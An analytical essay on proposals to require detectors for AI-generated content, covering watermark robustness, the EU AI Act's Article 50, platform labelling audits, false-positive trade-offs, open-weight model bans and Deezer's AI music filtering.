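Combining detectors also increases false positives. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, about 9.6% of human texts (1 − 0.99¹⁰) will get at least one false flag. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.1%, which requires stricter thresholds that miss more AI text. The group did not discuss this, though the tool is essential to its plan.

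### Evasion, errors and cost

The group expected people to evade detectors with paraphrasing software, and thought the resulting arms race would happen with or without a law. It proposed that the law require a detector that is reliable "in the current adversarial context", so that builders would have to keep up with known attacks. It accepted that no detector would be perfect.

OpenAI's text detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words change, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely. That may be true, but what remains in a short passage can be too weak to detect. A detector like this will catch people who paste in long answers unchanged but will often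 miss people who try to avoid detection.

The group left acceptable error rates to whoever interprets the law, and did not want the law to name a method, because technology and attacks would change. Its one firm requirement was that testers use human and AI content that was not in the detector's training data. This leaves unclear what happens if nobody can build a reliable detector. A strict reading of the rule would then ban new models. If "reliable" just means the best that anyone can currently do, almost any detector might pass. With detection at 17% after moderate editing, regulators would have had to choose between these readings immediately.

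A later European Commission (2026) study made the standard more precise by assessing text-marking techniques on five criteria, including how well they distinguish AI text from human text and how well the marks survive editing. Its definition of reliability includes how hard a mark is to forge, because a forger could make an innocent person's writing look AI-generated. The study called existing techniques promising.

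To address the cost of detectors, the group suggested that companies could earn advertising revenue from them, small firms could build on open-source tools, and governments could fund research. It also noted that having no detector has drawbacks, such as the hours teachers spend checking essays. According to Anthropic, watermarking adds no tokens and has a negligible effect on speed.

### OpenAI's unreleased detector

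The larger drawback may be lost customers. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had built a detector for ChatGPT's text and kept it internal for two years. The detector was reportedly 99.9% effective on long enough texts. One obstacle was reportedly a survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had reliable detection and a rival did not. OpenAI said at the time that it was also concerned about evasion and the effect on non-native English speakers.

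The 99.9% figure is compatible with the 80% reported in 2026, since watermarks are much easier to detect in long texts. The survey is weaker evidence, because people often don't do what they say they will, but it gives the best argument for a law. If users prefer undetectable text, the first company to offer a detector may lose business, and a law that applies to every company removes that disadvantage.

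Knott and colleagues also argued that companies would want detectors for their own use, because models can deteriorate when developers train them on AI output. That is a good reason to build a detector, but OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can want one without wanting the public to have it.

### Article 50(2) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adopted part of the idea. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is marked in a machine-readable format and "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking costs into account. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. An accompanying recital lists watermarks and logs among the possible methods.

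Unlike the group's rule, Article 50(2) doesn't require a company to demonstrate a detector before releasing a model, and it doesn't say that the public must get one. It also requires only what is feasible, so a company can still release a model when reliable detection isn't feasible. Knott defended that limit in the 2024 talk, saying that companies shouldn't have to do the impossible but couldn't ignore known ways to counter evasion.

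The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems launched earlier. To help companies comply, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). About 190 organisations have signed it, according to Anthropic. Uuk reports in *The Watermarking Era* (2026) that the drafters set the minimum length for watermarked text at 200 tokens after discussing it with major providers.

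The group predicted in 2024 that companies would extend detection beyond Europe, because they often use the same models everywhere. The early results are mixed. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, saying it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would watermark ChatGPT's text in the EU and let developers elsewhere opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

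### What the public can check in late 2026

The major developers now offer the public some free detectors, but mostly for pictures and sound.

| Developer | What anyone can check | Who can use the fuller or text detector |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images and audio | Researchers first, for text |
| Google | Images and video, by asking Gemini | Early testers and journalists |
| Anthropic | Files with a provenance record | Approved organisations, for text |

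OpenAI opened its image checker in May 2026 and added audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The checker looks for a SynthID watermark and for a provenance record, which is signed information attached to the file. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because people can remove these signals. EBU notes that the tool can't check OpenAI's videos. Both OpenAI and Google use SynthID for images, which is a step towards the group's combined tool.

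OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that its text detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and schools, with wider access planned. On six older Claude models, developers who change certain settings may get text without a reliable watermark. Goedecke, a blogger, reads the code as eventually requiring free checks for every EU citizen. However, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that most people still couldn't test a text for Claude's watermark as of November 2026.

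There is a reasonable case for some restrictions, because a cheat with unlimited access could keep rewording an essay until the detector stopped flagging it. But the group's main argument was that readers should be able to check content themselves, and they still can't do that for text. A teacher may get access through a school, but a parent or an accused student has to rely on someone else's check.

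### The group's influence on the AI Act

In the 2024 talk, Knott said that the proposal "was incorporated into the EU's AI Act". This is too strong, because the Act contains neither the condition of release nor the free public detector. In its 2024 paper, the group more cautiously called the proposal influential in shaping new rules in the EU and the United States.

The proposal may have influenced the European Parliament's amendments to the Act, but the timing makes this hard to prove. In its October 2023 paper, the group wrote that Parliament had made "some reference to our proposal" in the amendments. Parliament adopted them on 14 June 2023, before the group published its July report, which cites them. Legislators could have learned of the proposal through earlier drafts or conversations, and the group thanked Commission officials in the October paper for useful discussions. But the amendment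 the group quoted covered only transparency about AI content and did not mention a detector.

The final text is closer to the proposal. It requires output to be detectable, and the recital mentions logging, a method the group had promoted when few others were discussing it. But others were also calling for similar measures. China had required providers to mark AI content in 2022, and in early 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had asked for watermarking.

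The group's role in the code of practice is easier to establish, because Pedreschi co-chaired the drafting. OpenAI says it also contributed, along with hundreds of others.

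## The proposal that media, social media and search companies use detectors

A law that makes AI companies build detectors leaves open who should use them, a question Knott and colleagues took up in their 2024 paper. They expected reliable detectors to be available often but not always, since people trying to evade detection would sometimes be ahead of the detectors.

The paper starts from two problems. Generative AI lets people hand in work that they didn't produce and may not understand, and it lets one person publish far more than before. The group expected schools and employers to deal with the first problem on their own, because a university that gives degrees for work its students can't explain will lose its reputation, and so will a firm whose staff can't vouch for their reports. In the group's view, a teacher would use a detector's result as a reason to talk to the student and check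 that the student understood the essay, not as proof of cheating.

The group was less confident that market pressure would solve the second problem, because some of the companies that spread content benefit from having more of it. It therefore proposed rules for them.

### Duties for each type of company

Newspapers and broadcasters depend on their audiences' trust, so they have a reason to check what they publish. But the group thought many were slow to adapt. It argued that they have a moral duty to run reliable detectors on everything they publish, and recommended that lawmakers consider making it a legal one. Editors could still publish AI content with a clear flag, such as a line of text or a picture of a robot holding a pen. Realistic fake photographs and recordings might need stricter treatment. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which the group cites, recommends that news outlets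 not use them.

Social media companies have less reason to act. US law generally doesn't hold them responsible for what users post, and users who lose their reputation can open another account. The group wanted the law to require these companies to screen every post. A platform would label ordinary AI posts and leave them up. If one person or group ran many accounts that spread AI content for a single goal, the platform would remove all those accounts. It would also rank users lower if they posted AI content in bulk just to earn advertising money, and the penalty would grow as they posted more.

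Users could choose to see no AI content, or the platform could hide it from everyone who hadn't asked for it. Each company would regularly publish how much AI content it had found, how the amount changed around elections, how much it had removed and how many users had opted out.

For search engines, the concern was websites that people fill with AI text to attract visitors cheaply. The group wanted search companies to exclude sites with large amounts of undisclosed AI content and rank borderline ones lower. It thought the companies would want to do this anyway to keep users' trust, but that regulators should check because Google faces so little competition.

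All of these companies would have to tell users when no reliable detector was running. Otherwise people might assume that anything without a flag was human-made.

### Errors among millions of posts

Suppose a platform screens posts with a detector that catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Users can trust its flags more when a larger share of the posts are AI-made.

| Share of posts made by AI | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flags that are correct |
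|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800,000 | 80,000 | 96% |
| 2% | 180,000 | 98,000 | 65% |

In the second case, about one flag in three is wrong, although the detector is the same. If a stricter setting wrongly flags only 0.1% of human posts but catches 70% of AI ones, the detector flags 140,000 AI posts and 9,800 human ones, so about 93% of its flags are correct. However, it misses 60,000 AI posts instead of 20,000.

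The group would accept that trade-off. It argued that companies should mainly try to avoid false positives, because a wrong flag can damage someone's reputation and limit what they can say. It also wanted checks that the errors don't fall mostly on particular groups of people. Suppose a tenth of human posts come from people writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of those posts. Its overall false positive rate could still be 1%, but half of the false flags would then be on those writers' posts.

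Some feeds are probably closer to the 20% case. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites a June 2025 audit in which roughly a quarter of top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok contained AI content. Even at 20%, a platform with these error rates would wrongly label 80,000 of every 10 million posts.

### Work made by people and AI together

The group did not want detectors to label a text AI-generated if a person wrote it and asked a chatbot to tidy it up. The AI company can see the user's prompts, so the group suggested that the company leave out the watermark, or keep the text out of its log, when a person did a sizeable part of the work.

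This is fair to honest writers but creates a loophole. A student could have one company's model write an essay, then paste it into another's and ask for light corrections. The second company would mistake the essay for a person's draft and leave its output unmarked. If the corrections changed enough words, they could also weaken the first company's watermark. The group didn't say how large a person's share has to be, and any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

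### Free expression

Moderating what people post normally limits their freedom of expression, but the group argued that AI content may be different. Someone who posts something that an AI produced from scratch has passed it on but hasn't expressed it, so moderating it restricts their expression less. The more a person contributed to the content, the stronger their rights are. The group meant its strongest measures for posts in which a person had little or no part, particularly anonymous ones.

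However, passing on content is also a form of expression. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart" information, and someone who hands out a leaflet that another person wrote is using that freedom. A user who picks one AI cartoon out of fifty to mock a government minister is making a political point, even if the prompt took ten seconds to write. Anonymity is a poor reason to give a post less protection, because people who criticise their employers or governments often need to stay anonymous. A detector also can't measure how much thought went into a prompt.

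The group's argument is therefore strongest for labels, which leave the post in place, and for limits on mass posting. It is weaker for removing anything. A better reason to remove coordinated accounts is that they mislead people about how many users hold a view, whether people or AI wrote the posts.

### Provenance records and research funding

Detectors look for signs that content came from AI, while a provenance record can also show that a photograph came from a camera. Under C2PA, the main standard for these records, a camera or editing program attaches signed information about a file's origin and edits. Readers could then be more cautious about files without a record.

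The group wanted laws to support such records alongside detectors, because the two methods fail in different ways. Bad actors can ignore the rules for AI companies, and copying a file can strip out its record. The group also wanted a way to certify that a person made something without revealing their identity, and mentioned Germany's electronic identity cards as a possible model. This would be especially important for a witness who films police violence and has good reason to stay anonymous.

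Later tests support the case for using both methods. The Washington Post posted a video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, and none kept its C2PA record, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI files to four platforms, and most of the original signals were gone when they downloaded the files again. But Google's and OpenAI's checking tools, which can look for watermarks, could still recognise files from the models they cover.

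The group also called for public funding of detection research and for help with small companies' compliance costs. It suggested that researchers might keep some results private so that people trying to evade detection couldn't use them. That could protect a detector for a while, but it would make it harder for outsiders to check the error rates that the scheme depends on.

### A ban on open-weight frontier models

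The group's most contested proposal was to ban open-weight releases of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and delete the code that adds a watermark. The developer can't log what the model produces there. People can also use the model to practise evading other companies' detectors. The group thought a ban would do "a great deal" to help detection. It acknowledged that the AI Alliance promotes open release and that Kapoor and colleagues took a more equivocal view of the risks.

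A ban would take away large benefits. With open weights, a hospital can use a model without sending patients' records to another company, researchers can study how the model works, and small firms don't have to depend on a few suppliers. A ban might also fail, because someone who wants to disguise AI text only needs a model that can reword sentences, and no law can recall the ones people have already downloaded. The group had itself pointed out in October 2023 that developers can train small models to imitate large ones, which is a reason to doubt a rule that covers only frontier models.

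It would also need international agreement, because a ban in only the United States and Europe would leave people free to download models that developers release elsewhere, including in China. The group was still right that open models are a serious problem for detection. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI models, put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed ones on benchmark scores. Benchmarks don't measure how human a text sounds, but a gap this small suggests that open models can produce very convincing content.

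### What the law requires of publishers and platforms

The EU's AI Act now covers part of what the group wanted from news media. Since August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes (AI images, audio or video that could pass as authentic). They must also disclose AI text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

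The group had objected to the exception for reviewed text, saying that "human review" was too vague, that people checking a lot of AI text tend to trust it too much, and that readers have a right to know how much AI content they are getting. The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines address some of these objections. According to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026), a reviewer must have relevant expertise and at least check the facts, and a spell-check doesn't count. If an editor approves an article and AI then changes it, the exception no longer applies. But a newspaper that follows these rules still doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote the article.

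Article 50 does not cover platforms that only host other people's content. The guidelines "strongly encourage" them to preserve labels, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce "systemic risks" to society, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe such labels as a clear expectation but not a direct legal obligation.

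This is much less than a duty to screen every post. The Digital Services Act's labelling measure covers only images, audio and video, so it leaves out the AI-written websites that worried the group. The law has also not produced the public totals the group wanted. Users cannot filter the EU's database of moderation decisions for labelling decisions by Instagram, TikTok, X or YouTube.

Rijsbosch and colleagues list China and California among the other places with legal duties to mark or disclose AI content. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* adds India, South Korea and Vietnam, which have approved rules or will soon apply them.

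### How often platforms label AI content

For its March 2026 audit, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram only 15 of 105. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), Instagram recognised some of Meta's AI images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't, because they weren't reading the part of the file where Meta records that AI made the image.

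Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test in September with 17 files from ten AI tools. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17, TikTok 10, X 7, and YouTube 5 of the 8 it received. Instagram did far better than in March, though the two tests used different tools and the September one was small. Both tests used only AI-made files, so they cannot show how often platforms wrongly label human work, the error the group most wanted to avoid.

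The researchers also collected 10,722 real posts, mostly by searching for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and examined 500 of them closely. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The true share labelled may be lower, since the researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it and may have missed the most convincing fakes.

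YouTube began detecting and labelling realistic AI videos automatically in May 2026. Creators can usually correct a label they think is wrong, which fits the group's concern about false positives but also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels. No creator can remove a label if the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or has a C2PA record showing that it is fully AI-generated. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) says that a label alone doesn't affect recommendations. Other platforms are closer to the group's idea of ranking AI content lower. LinkedIn now recommends posts less if it classes them as AI "slop", and Snapchat no longer recommends wholly AI-made videos in its Spotlight feed, according to the trade site Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (2026).

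### How labels affect readers

The studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review have mixed results. Several found that labels help people recognise AI content and can help counter misinformation. Others found that labels can make people doubt true claims that come with AI content, and can make unlabelled misleading AI content more believable. The last effect is a serious problem if platforms label only a third of deepfakes, because the labels could make the other two thirds more persuasive. It also supports the group's advice to warn users when detection isn't working.

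Some studies also found that people engage less with labelled posts. This gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI, so a system that relies on their honesty will probably miss many of the posts that matter most.

### Deezer

The music streaming service Deezer has done much of what the group proposed for social media. It has used its own detector since early 2025, and labels albums that contain fully AI-generated music. It also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which is stricter than the group's plan to rank mass posters lower. In October 2026 it announced a setting, due before the end of the year, that will let users remove AI music from search results.

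*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Deezer had excluded over 42 million of them from recommendations by August 2026. Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer says that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that the tracks were played artificially to collect royalties.

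Deezer trained its detector on examples from music generators such as Suno and Udio. In a survey it commissioned, 97% of respondents couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one. The detector suggests that outsiders can still detect some AI content that people can't, although the group expected this to get harder. Deezer sells the technology, so it has an interest in presenting it well.

False positives could also do serious harm to new musicians. On a day when half the uploads are AI-made, about 90,000 tracks are human-made, and a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of those would keep 900 out of recommendations.

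Deezer did this without any law requiring it. It had a commercial reason, because fake streams threaten the royalty payments that its business depends on. A social network that earns advertising money from AI videos has much less reason to do the same.
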